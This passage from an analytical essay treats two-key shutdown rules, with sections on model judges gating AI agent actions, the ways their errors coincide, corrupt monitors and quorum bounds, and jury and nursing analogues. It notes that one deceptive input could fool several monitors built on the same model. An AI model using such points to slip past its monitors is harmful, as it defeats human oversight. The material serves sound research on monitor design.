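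The result held up when Kohli reworded the instructions, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. In a second task, where the judges chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44. But both tasks, language inference and preference judgement, are quite different from safety monitoring. People themselves disagree about many of the sentence pairs, and no judge was deciding whether to halt anything. Kohli's correlation also combines all kinds of items, whereas a two-key rule depends on how errors coincide within the safe cases and within the dangerous cases separately.

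*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is much closer to the running example. It studies gates that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent can carry it out. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of these 560, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 1.1%. By the formula above, the correlation between their errors is about 0.43.

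Pairing a judge with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules worked better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions alone but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. These results come from written test cases, without an attacker who adapts to the gates. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions they weren't designed for.

In Yang's analysis, either monitor can block an action alone, so pairing different kinds of monitors catches more dangerous actions. If both had to approve a block, such a pair would catch fewer, because their misses overlap less and a miss by either one would let the action through. Two model judges would miss 10.5 + 10.5 − 5.2 = 15.8% of the dangerous actions, while the rules paired with one judge would miss about 22.6%. A designer who pairs different kinds of monitors under a two-key rule has to show that avoiding false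 alarms justifies the extra misses.

### Measuring shared errors

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) finds that more accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right on about 92% of 400 preference judgements. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. A group of ten weaker judges, made from five openly available models each given two styles of instruction, had a correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

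Hossain and colleagues propose using a small set of examples with trusted answers, about 100 in their tests, to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Developers would use those examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new cases, and would measure again when the judges or the task change. The proposal is sensible, but the gains were modest. On eight fact-checking datasets, their selection procedure chose plain majority voting every time. A hundred examples would also be far too few to measure how judges handle rare dangers. In the running example, a random hundred cases would contain about one danger, so the plant would have to collect or stage dangerous cases deliberately.

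Hossain and colleagues also warn against using the number of effective votes to predict the accuracy of a majority vote. A majority vote of the three leading models, with 1.4 effective votes, was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 with 3.8 effective votes. In another test, the researchers altered the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias were wrong together more often. The correlation among all the votes fell, so the panel looked more independent even though its decisions had become less reliable.

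*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) reports a related limit. Seven models judged whether pieces of code were correct, and Shu replaced one randomly chosen vote with the result of running some of the code's tests. The number of effective votes did not measurably change, but accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points on the cases where the panel had split four to three. Accuracy could not change on the other cases, because one vote can only reverse a majority of one. With two keys, the corresponding cases are those where one monitor has approved the stop and the other's decision determines whether it happens. The average correlation is a poor guide to how good the other monitor's judgement is in those cases.

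### Making monitors less alike

The most dependable way to keep two monitors from making the same errors is to give them different evidence. In nuclear early warning, for example, the United States looks for confirmation of a missile attack from two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines shortly after launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. A real attack should show up on both, while a fault or misleading light that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to affect the other.

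In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. Soviet ground radar never showed any missiles. A false alarm could be catastrophic because a warning officer who confirms an attack could set off retaliation rather than a harmless halt. Waiting for a second sensor takes minutes out of a missile flight of about half an hour.

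Different sensors do not help if their signals pass through the same faulty equipment. In November 1979, an exercise scenario got into the live computers of the American warning system and appeared on the displays as a massive Soviet attack. Officers discovered the mistake by checking directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

The same remedy is available for language models. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a panel of judges that check facts without consulting any source, so they can miss the same false claims. Its remedy is to send the riskiest approvals to a further check against evidence. Adding another judge with the same blind spot would not provide that check.

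*Different methods* can help even when both monitors look at the same thing, as Yang's text-matching rules did. They cannot remove the overlap caused by dangers that are hard for any monitor to detect. Yang estimated that this shared difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the correlation between model judges, depending on how one measures difficulty and what counts as a miss.

Different training is a less reliable safeguard against shared errors than it sounds. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But Kohli's three most correlated pairs each spanned two families, and Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. Errors were far less correlated between leading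 and weaker models, at 0.07. But the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would be poor choices to hold a veto over a safety stop.

*Different employers* matter because two inspectors with different instruments and training may still answer to the same boss. If that boss wants a competitor's plant shut or a troublesome department halted, he or she can pressure both inspectors to approve. Giving the second key to an inspector from another organisation protects against this. It also gives that organisation a veto over every intervention, so the owner should ask what the organisation would gain by using it.

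### When one monitor acts in bad faith

A corrupt monitor, whether a bribed inspector or a hacked program, can choose which errors to make. It can block every necessary intervention under joint approval and halt a safe plant at will under single approval. No rule for combining two monitors' decisions prevents both.

Suppose that one of two monitors, A and B, may be corrupt, that nobody knows which, and that an honest monitor always judges correctly. The owner wants a rule under which a corrupt monitor can neither stop a safe plant nor block the rescue of a dangerous one. Consider two situations:

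1. The plant is safe. A is honest and refuses to approve a stop. B is corrupt and approves one. The rule must keep the plant running.
2. The plant is in danger. B is honest and approves a stop. A is corrupt and refuses. The rule must stop the plant.

In both situations, A refuses and B approves. A rule that depends only on what the monitors report must therefore produce the same result in both, and whichever result it produces is wrong in one of them.

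Written reasons or a long discussion don't help if a corrupt monitor can imitate an honest one. In situation 1, B can report exactly what an honest B would in a real emergency, and in situation 2, A can report exactly what an honest A would on a quiet day. Deciding at random doesn't help either. If the rule stops the plant with probability q when the monitors disagree, it fails with probability q in situation 1 and 1 − q in situation 2, and these always add up to 1.

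The argument fails if the owner has evidence that a corrupt monitor cannot forge, such as a gauge she can read herself. That gauge is in effect a third monitor. When one of three monitors is corrupt, a 2-of-3 rule achieves both aims, because the two honest monitors always outvote the corrupt one.

A corrupt monitor can exploit the mistakes of honest ones. Suppose it can always identify the correct outcome and votes for the wrong one, while the other monitors err independently at the rates in the running example.

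| Rule, with one corrupt monitor | Misses | False alarms | Expected loss, L = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | 100% | 5% | 1.05C |
| Single approval | 10% | 100% | 1.09C |
| 2-of-3 | 19% | 9.75% | 0.29C |

With joint approval, the plant would do slightly worse than with no shutdown procedure, which would lose it 1.00C per case. The 2-of-3 rule does far better but is no longer very good. In a dangerous case, both honest monitors must approve to overcome the corrupt one's refusal, so they miss 19% of dangerous cases, as an ordinary two-key pair would. In a safe case, a false alarm from either honest monitor is enough to cause a shutdown, because the corrupt one also approves. With one reliable monitor known to be honest, the plant would lose only 0.15C per case.

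The same counting works for larger groups. Let f now stand for the number of corrupt monitors instead of the false-alarm rate. Under a k-of-n rule, the corrupt monitors cannot force a stop by themselves if k is at least f + 1. The n − f honest monitors can bring about a stop without them if n − f is at least k. Both conditions can hold only if

n ≥ 2f + 1

With one corrupt monitor, this means three monitors and two approvals, and with two corrupt monitors, it means five monitors and three approvals. No rule works with fewer monitors, because the owner could then divide them into two camps of at most f each, and either camp might be the corrupt one, as with A and B.

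This reasoning is standard in research on *Byzantine quorum systems*, which let a group act correctly even if some members lie or stop responding. A quorum is a set of members whose agreement is enough to act. Every quorum must contain at least one honest member, and the honest members must be able to form a quorum on their own. The bound of 2f + 1 assumes that a trusted party counts the votes. If the monitors must agree on a verdict by exchanging messages that may arrive arbitrarily late, they need at least 3f + 1 members.

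When applying the formula, the owner should count how many monitors a single act of corruption could capture. If two of three inspectors work for the same firm, one bribe to its director may buy both votes, so f is 2 rather than 1. Three programs that run the same language model have the same weakness, because an input written to deceive one will probably deceive all three.

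## How a second key changes what each monitor approves

Honest monitors may also depart from their own evidence. A monitor that knows a halt needs two approvals may have good reason to approve the halt even when its own gauge looks normal, or may stop checking the gauge carefully. The error rates an owner measured for a monitor working alone may therefore be wrong once it is paired with another.

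### The one case in which an answer matters

In the running example, the supervisor and the engineer at the chemical plant each read a separate gauge. Each gauge shows an alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones, and is quiet otherwise. The error rates calculated earlier assume that each monitor approves a stop after an alarm and refuses one after a quiet reading.

Now the engineer has a quiet reading and must answer without knowing what the supervisor has seen. If he refuses, the plant keeps running whatever she does. Her answer changes the outcome only if he approves, in which case she is *pivotal*, so she should choose the answer that would be better in that case. If he approves only after an alarm, she should answer as if he has seen one, even though he probably hasn't.

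When L = 100C, stopping the plant is justified if the odds of danger are at least 1 to 100. With one alarm and one quiet reading, the odds are 1 to 52, so the monitor with the quiet reading should still approve the stop.

This means that "approve only after your own alarm" is not a Nash equilibrium, because if one monitor follows that policy, the other does better by abandoning it. At L = 10C, odds of 1 to 52 are too low to justify a stop, so following one's own gauge is an equilibrium. The break-even between joint and single approval is L = 52C. Above that, the monitors have a reason to approve against their own evidence, and the owner would do better to let either of them stop the plant alone.

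### Why unanimous juries may convict the innocent

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries that can convict only unanimously. Many people assume that the unanimity rule protects innocent defendants at the price of letting more guilty ones go. The argument against this assumption has five premises:

1. The defendant is guilty or innocent, and no juror knows which.
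2. Each juror has a private piece of evidence that points the right way more often than not. Given the truth, one juror's evidence tells nothing about another's.
3. All the jurors agree on how sure they must be before convicting.
4. They vote without discussing the case, and the defendant goes free unless everyone votes to convict.
5. Each juror votes in whichever way gives the best expected result, given how the others vote.

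By the fourth premise, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If the others vote according to their evidence, all of their evidence must in that case point to guilt. A juror whose own evidence points to innocence should then regard it as probably misleading and vote to convict. But the other jurors can reason the same way, and if everyone always voted to convict, the votes would contain no information. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all jurors follow the same policy, those with evidence of innocence sometimes vote to convict, just often enough that neither vote is better for them than the other.

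Suppose guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and each of twelve jurors has evidence that is right 80% of the time and wants to convict only if at least 90% sure of guilt. A juror who knew that her own evidence pointed to innocence but the other eleven jurors' evidence pointed to guilt would put the odds of guilt at about a million to one. In the symmetric equilibrium, jurors whose evidence points to innocence still vote to convict 58% of the time.

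| Rule and voting | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, jurors follow their evidence | almost none | 93% |
| Unanimity, symmetric equilibrium | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7 of 12 votes, jurors follow their evidence | 0.4% | 2% |

When seven votes are needed, following the evidence is an equilibrium. The unanimous jury therefore makes both kinds of error more often than the majority jury. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also find that the risk to an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury, in this example from 0.5% with six jurors to 0.7% with twelve.

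### When a rubber stamp does better

Two monitors at L = 100C have a symmetric equilibrium of the same kind. Let s be the share of quiet readings on which each monitor approves anyway. It approves in 0.9 + 0.1s of dangerous cases and 0.05 + 0.95s of safe ones. With a quiet reading, it is indifferent between approving and refusing when

(1/99) × (1/9.5) × (0.9 + 0.1s)/(0.05 + 0.95s) = 1/100

The left side is the odds of danger given a monitor's own quiet reading and the other monitor's approval. Solving gives s = 0.049, so each monitor approves on about 4.9% of its quiet readings. If s were higher, an approval would be weaker evidence of danger, and a monitor with a quiet reading would do better to refuse.

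In another equilibrium, one monitor always approves and the other follows its gauge. The first has no reason to change, because its answer matters only when the second has seen an alarm, and one alarm is enough to justify a stop. The second therefore decides alone. An alarm gives it odds of 1 to 5.5 and a quiet reading gives 1 to 940, so it does best by following its gauge.

| What the monitors do, at L = 100C | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss |
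|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their gauges (not an equilibrium) | 19% | 0.25% | 0.192C |
| Both also approve on 4.9% of quiet readings | 18.1% | 0.93% | 0.190C |
| One always approves, the other follows its gauge | 10% | 5% | 0.150C |

The symmetric equilibrium is barely better than following the gauges. In 10,000 cases, it catches about one more danger but causes 67 more needless stops. The improvement is much larger if one monitor approves everything. Suppose the engineer is asked for her signature only after the supervisor has approved, which happens in 585 of the 10,000 cases. Her reading would be quiet in 479 of them, 9 dangerous and 470 safe. Signing anyway would avoid losses of 900C in the dangerous cases and cause losses of 470C from needless stops in the safe ones.

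Rubber-stamping can therefore be rational, even for someone who cares only about the plant. With only yes-or-no readings, no other pair of policies under joint approval gives a lower expected loss at this ratio of L to C. But the second monitor can do no better than approve regardless of its reading, and the plant then does no better than it would with one monitor. Under single approval, the plant's expected loss would have been 0.107C.

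Having the engineer sign everything also removes the protection against abuse, because a supervisor who knows this can halt the plant whenever he likes. And the two must agree on which of them will sign everything. If both do, the plant stops in every case, at an expected loss of 0.99C.

A rubber stamp is unnecessary if each monitor sees a score rather than just an alarm or no alarm, because each can then approve on moderately worrying scores and refuse on reassuring ones. The thresholds that gave joint approval its lowest loss, 0.076C, are also an equilibrium. At those thresholds, a borderline score is about five times as likely in a safe case as in a dangerous one, while the other monitor's approval is about five times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one. These ratios cancel, leaving the odds of danger at about 1 to 100, where stopping and continuing are equally good. Two monitors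 that shared the owner's aims and knew the error rates could therefore settle on the right thresholds without instructions.

### Discussion, retrials and an experiment

Real jurors talk before they vote, and a split jury usually leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds each of these features to the model in turn. In both versions, voting according to one's evidence is an equilibrium under general conditions, and unanimity then does better than any other voting rule.

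If acquittal also requires unanimity and a split jury leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote can decide the outcome either when all the others vote to convict or when they all vote to acquit. Having the deciding vote therefore no longer implies that everyone else has seen evidence of guilt. A juror who votes against a conviction also risks less, because another jury will hear the case.

The plant could copy this by calling in a new pair of monitors whenever a pair disagrees, until one agrees. With independent errors and L = 100C, it is then an equilibrium for each monitor to follow their own gauge. The plant would miss 1.2% of dangers and stop needlessly in 0.28% of safe cases, for an expected loss of 0.015C, not counting the cost of the extra monitors. This assumes that the danger does not strike while the extra monitors are working. If it always struck before the second pair could report,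 the plant would miss 19% of dangers, as it does under an ordinary two-key rule.

Discussion helps because, if the supervisor and the engineer both want what is best for the plant and tell each other what their gauges show, they will agree on what to do. At L = 100C, they will both approve whenever either has seen an alarm. The plant then gets the same results as under single approval, with a loss of 0.107C, although the rule still requires two signatures. At L = 10C, they would approve only if both had seen an alarm.

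This reply depends on the monitors sharing aims. A monitor that is keener to stop than its partner has a reason to claim an alarm it has not seen, and the partner then has a reason to ignore the claim. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen doubted unanimity encouraged discussion as well as some people had supposed.

Having the monitors vote in turn does not by itself restore honest voting. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione (2000) showed that the counterintuitive predictions also hold when jurors vote one after another. The second voter then sees the first voter's approval instead of having to imagine it.

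*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people actually reason like this, using groups of three and six. Each group had to identify which of two jars it had been assigned, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with three red and seven blue. Each person privately saw one ball drawn from the group's jar and then voted. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed unanimity to choose the jar that stood for guilt. Some groups took a straw vote first.

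Under a unanimity rule with no straw vote, the theory predicts that people who see a ball suggesting innocence will vote for guilt 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. In the experiment, more than a third did so in groups of three and nearly half in groups of six. Many people therefore voted against their own evidence, although less often than predicted in the larger groups.

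The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. Contrary to the prediction, they convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Under unanimity, a single holdout prevents a conviction, so small departures from the predicted behaviour can greatly change the conviction rate. If six people each vote for guilt half the time when their evidence suggests innocence, an innocent defendant has about an 8% chance of conviction, compared with 19% at the predicted rate. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them.

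In line with common intuition, the experiment indicates that a second key will probably reduce needless stops at a plant, even if some monitors sign against their own evidence. But the plant's owner cannot assume that every monitor who signs saw an alarm.

### Unequal blame

Monitors may also disagree about how bad each error is. Suppose the company reprimands the engineer for every needless stop and would dismiss her after an accident, and she considers dismissal 20 times as bad as a reprimand. If one missed danger in five leads to an accident, a missed danger is on average 4 times as bad for her as a needless stop, while for the company it is 100 times as bad. This gap is hard to avoid because an accident can harm the company far more than the company can penalize an employee.

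If both monitors can see all the evidence, the more reluctant one determines when the plant stops. A supervisor who weighs the errors as the company does wants to stop once the odds of danger reach 1 to 100, but the engineer wants to wait until they reach 1 to 4. Because the stop needs her signature, she can veto it, and the plant keeps running until the odds reach 1 to 4. If one approval were enough, the supervisor would stop the plant at 1 to 100.

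When each monitor sees only its own gauge, the result can be worse. If the engineer sees an alarm, the odds of danger are 1 to 5.5, slightly too low for her to approve the intervention. If she knew that the supervisor had seen an alarm too, the odds would be 3.3 to 1 and she would approve it.

But the supervisor can work out that she will never sign after a quiet reading, so his signature matters only when her reading is not quiet. In that case, he would put the odds at 1 to 52 even if his own reading were quiet. That is good enough for him, so he signs every time. She can work this out too, so she learns nothing from his signature. The odds are back to 1 to 5.5, and she refuses to sign.

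In equilibrium, the plant never stops, even when both gauges show an alarm and both people would want a stop if they could see both gauges. The expected loss is 1.00C, the same as with no shutdown procedure. A supervisor less eager to stop the plant would serve the company better. If he thought a missed danger was only 40 times as bad as a needless stop, he would refuse to sign after a quiet reading. His signature would then show that he had seen an alarm, so the engineer would also sign after seeing one herself, and the loss would fall to 0.192C.

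Showing her the supervisor's gauge would solve that problem but wouldn't change her standard of 1 to 4. To match her standard to its own, the company would have to make her penalty for a missed danger 25 times as large relative to her penalty for a needless stop. It can hardly make dismissal 25 times worse, so it would have to make reprimands for needless stops very mild.

### Looking less carefully because someone else is looking

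Paying attention takes effort, and a second monitor changes how much that effort is worth. Take L = 10C, where the second key is useful and each monitor should follow its gauge. If one monitor looks carefully, the other can cut the expected loss from 0.060C to 0.021C by looking too instead of simply signing, a gain of about 0.038C per case. Suppose the effort of looking is equivalent to a loss of 0.03C for each monitor. The plant as a whole is then better off if both look.

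Now suppose the two monitors share the plant's losses equally. Each would receive only half of the gain from looking, which is about 0.019C if the other monitor looks and 0.020C if the other doesn't. Neither amount is enough to justify the effort, so neither monitor looks, and the company loses the whole benefit of its shutdown procedure. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the general problem in 1982 under the name *moral hazard in teams*. When people share the result of their joint work and nobody can observe each one's effort, they tend to do too little.

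Joint approval also means that much of each monitor's work makes no difference. If both monitors follow their gauges, one monitor's answer affects the outcome in only 585 of 10,000 cases, because the other has refused in the rest. Nicola Persico studied committees whose members must make an effort to inform themselves, and concluded in 2004 that a rule close to unanimity can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough.

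A monitor might excuse its carelessness by thinking that the other will catch its mistakes. The other monitor does block 95% of its false alarms, but it cannot correct a miss, because an intervention needs both approvals. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly warned in 2004 that adding guard forces could make a nuclear site less secure if each force relied on the others to stop an intruder.

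### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have tested how a second checker affects attention more thoroughly than most industries have. Before a nurse gives certain medicines, a second nurse checks the drug, the dose and the patient. Both nurses must agree to give the medicine, so either one can stop it. The protective act, withholding a wrong dose, therefore needs only one nurse's approval, and the second check should catch more errors if both nurses check properly.

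There is little evidence that a second check reduces errors. One early clinical trial found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the trial's researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. A later review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found thirteen studies. Only three were of good quality, and only one of those found a benefit.

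In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. For 3,563 of the doses, hospital policy required an *independent* double check, in which neither nurse tells the other what she should find. The nurses did this for only 36 doses, or 1%. For another 3,296, or 92.5%, they did a *primed* check, in which one nurse gave the other some details beforehand, such as the drug's name. For the remaining 231, they did an incomplete check or none.

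A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records. Among doses for which policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did the check and 71 when they did not. Errors included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, double-checking was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, at an estimated cost to the hospital of about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

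For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without, a difference that remained statistically significant after adjustment. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure and so paid more attention to the answer. But because they chose when to double-check, the study cannot establish that the checks caused the lower error rate.

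Independent checks were too rare in Sydney to show whether they worked. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested this with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, who gave medicines in simulated shifts with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, while pairs checking independently caught 77.7%.

If each nurse in a pair had performed as well as a nurse working alone, and the two had missed errors independently, the pair would have caught about 89% of the errors. The second check produced about half of the expected gain. Some planted errors were probably harder for everyone to spot, which would explain part of the shortfall. But the trial also found direct evidence of *social loafing*, in which people work less hard in pairs than alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26%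 more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. As pairs, they caught 67% of the errors, compared with 73% alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs.

In an earlier simulation, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) also found that double-checking caught more errors than single-checking, though most double-checking pairs still missed them. Seven of 21 pairs assigned to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of 22 assigned to single-check.

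Even a completed check may be superficial. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that could still have been caught at the double check reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cautions that a record of a completed check does not establish that the check was independent or attentive.

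Reduced attention would do more harm under a two-key rule for shutdowns than it does at the bedside. Suppose each monitor in the running example relied on the other and missed 20% of dangers instead of 10%. The pair would still catch 96% of dangers if either could stop the plant alone, as either nurse can stop a dose, but only 64% if both had to approve the shutdown.

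## Mutual waiting as a coordination game

Suppose both monitors have read their gauges carefully, share the company's aims, and are convinced that the plant should stop. The plant may still keep running, because a monitor who signs alone can't stop it and can be embarrassed for having signed.

### Two stable outcomes

Let b be what each monitor gains if both turn their keys, and c what a monitor loses if it turns its key alone. A monitor that waits gets nothing. These are the monitors' own gains and losses, so c differs from C, the plant's cost of a needless stop. The supervisor and the engineer choose at the same moment, without seeing what the other does.

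| | Engineer turns her key | Engineer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor turns his key | each gains b | he loses c, she gets nothing |
| Supervisor waits | she loses c, he gets nothing | each gets nothing |

Each monitor does best by turning its key if it expects the other to do so, and by waiting if it expects the other to wait. Both turning and both waiting are therefore Nash equilibria. Both monitors prefer the first, but this gives neither a reason to turn its key while it expects the other to wait.

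Now suppose the supervisor thinks the engineer will turn her key with probability p. Turning his own is worth pb − (1 − p)c to him on average, which is more than nothing if

p > c/(b + c)

With b = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 2/12, or one in six. In a third equilibrium, each monitor turns its key with a probability of one in six, but this equilibrium is unstable. If either monitor became slightly more likely to turn its key, the other would do best to turn its own for certain, and if either became slightly less likely, the other would do best to wait.

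The one-in-six threshold is harder to reach with more keys, because a monitor then needs all the others to act. If each of the others acts independently with probability p, the chance that they all act is pⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of keys. With five keys, a monitor should act only if it estimates that each of the others is at least 64% likely to act. With fifteen keys, the minimum is 88%.

### Risk dominance

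The table does not show which of the two stable outcomes to expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in 1988. *Payoff dominance* selects the equilibrium that everyone prefers, which is always the stop. *Risk dominance* selects the equilibrium that is safer when nobody knows what the others will do. In a two-key game, risk dominance compares what a monitor loses by departing alone from each equilibrium. That loss is b when both are acting and c when both are waiting, so acting is risk-dominant if b is greater than c. Equivalently, acting is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a monitor when the other is equally likely to act or wait.

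Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, question this with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. You both gain if you both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90% sure that the other person will too. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

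### Why a worthwhile stop can fail

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) derives risk dominance from the players' own reasoning. In a *global game*, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. As the errors shrink towards zero, players who reason carefully end up at the risk-dominant outcome.

In the plant example, assume that c is still 2, that each monitor makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of b, and that every value of b was about equally likely beforehand. A monitor whose estimate is below zero waits whatever the other does, because it thinks the stop would do harm even if both approved it.

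A monitor whose estimate is just above zero will also wait. There is about an even chance that the other's estimate is below zero, in which case the other will wait, so the first monitor's expected gain from acting is at most about b/2 − c/2, which is negative when b is close to zero. This slightly raises the boundary below which both monitors wait, and a monitor just above the new boundary faces the same even chance that the other will wait. The boundary keeps rising until b/2 equals c/2, at b = 2.

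A stop worth 1.5 to each monitor therefore fails, even if both have estimated its value almost perfectly. Both would be better off stopping the plant whenever b is above zero, but they can't rely on each other until b is above c.

The argument so far explains why the monitors wait when b is less than c. Showing that they act when b is greater than c requires a matching starting point at the top, a situation so serious that a monitor would turn its key even if it were sure the other would not. Such situations are rare under a two-key rule because a lone key stops nothing. They exist only if turning a key has some value of its own, for example because an accident inquiry would clear anyone who had done so. If such situations are possible, the same reasoning works downwards from them, and both monitors act whenever b exceeds c. Otherwise, both monitors could still wait however large b is.

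Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, present the original example in a form that includes both starting points. Each player receives θ if both act, θ − 1 if only that player acts, and zero for waiting. With θ = b/(b + c), this is the two-key game with payoffs divided by b + c. The players act when their estimate of θ is above one half, the point where b equals c, although acting together would benefit them whenever θ is above zero. When θ is above 1, even acting alone is better than waiting. The case with b = 10 and c = 2 has θ = 0.83, so the theory predicts a stop.

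With more keys, the same approach demands a larger benefit. van Damme and Carlsson show that each player should act as if every possible number of companions, from none to all, were equally likely. If all n monitors must turn their keys, each then gives the others a chance of 1/n of all acting, and acting is worthwhile only if

b > (n − 1)c

With b = 10 and c = 2, a group of five monitors would act, but a group of seven would wait. Under Harsanyi and Selten's own version of risk dominance, all seven would still act, because it rests on a different assumption about what each player expects of the others. The two approaches are guaranteed to agree only in two-player games.

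### What this prediction leaves out

The prediction holds only if the monitors privately estimate the same thing, with independent errors, and cannot talk to each other. Acting must also become more attractive as the danger grows, and each monitor must trust the other to follow the reasoning through many rounds. Any of these conditions can fail at a real plant.

van Damme and Carlsson themselves show how much depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Their example is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. If the hunters are unsure how many hares the forest holds, fear of desertion spreads in the way just described. If each hunter instead has a small, independent chance of a hare running past, cooperation can survive. At the plant, suppose each monitor has a 5% chance of being called away for reasons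 of its own. The other would still act with probability 95%, far above the threshold of one in six, and both could go on expecting a stop.

Public information can also help the monitors coordinate on a stop. If a siren goes off in the control room, both monitors hear it and each knows that the other has heard it. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* lists the presence of public information among the main objections to global games theory, since in most settings where coordination matters, people's own interactions produce public information that they could coordinate on. It is harder to say what messages between the monitors can add.

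Two people in a control room seem unlikely to work through the long chain of reasoning, and van Damme and Carlsson concede that Rousseau credited his hunters with much less rationality than their proof requires. Morris and Shin make the good point that nobody needs to work through it. A monitor that simply treated the other's choice as a coin toss would behave the same way.

The experimental evidence on the theory is mixed. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* calls the support for it strong and cites two studies. But *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a two-player game in which only half of the subjects chose the strategy that led to the outcome that was both better for everyone and risk-dominant. Even a plant with b well above c should therefore not count on its monitors acting.

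### When either monitor could act alone

Monitors can also wait under single approval, because each hopes that the other will order the stop and bear the consequences, whereas under joint approval each waits because it fears that the other won't act. If the engineer tells the supervisor that she is about to approve, he has a reason to sign under joint approval but to do nothing under single approval.

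The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this kind of waiting in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member acts, but each member who acts loses something by doing so. Let b again be the benefit to each monitor, and let c now be what a monitor loses by ordering the stop, whether or not anyone else orders it. A monitor with no colleagues would act whenever b is greater than c.

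Suppose there are n monitors, and each waits with probability q. One that acts is sure of b − c. One that waits gets b unless all the others wait too, so its expected gain is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). A monitor is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which requires

b qⁿ⁻¹ = c, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

The probability that nobody acts is then

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

With b = 10 and c = 2, the ratio of cost to benefit is 0.2.

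| Monitors | Each one waits | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

Adding monitors makes inaction more likely, because each monitor becomes less willing to act, and this outweighs the increase in their number. At this ratio, the risk of inaction never exceeds 20%, however large the group. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) finds that larger groups also fail more often when several people may volunteer but only one is selected to do the job.

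Each monitor's expected payoff from this gamble is b − c = 8, the same as if it always acted. The group would do better if one monitor always acted and the others always waited, because the stop would be certain and only one monitor would incur c. This arrangement is also an equilibrium, whichever monitor acts, but as Diekmann (1993) points out, a group usually can't reach one without coordination.

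### How long the waiting lasts

So far, we have assumed that each monitor has one chance to act. In practice, each can often see whether the other has signed, and can sign at any time. Weesie (1994) distinguishes these two situations in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. When people can watch each other, they must decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else acts first, while the harm from delay grows.

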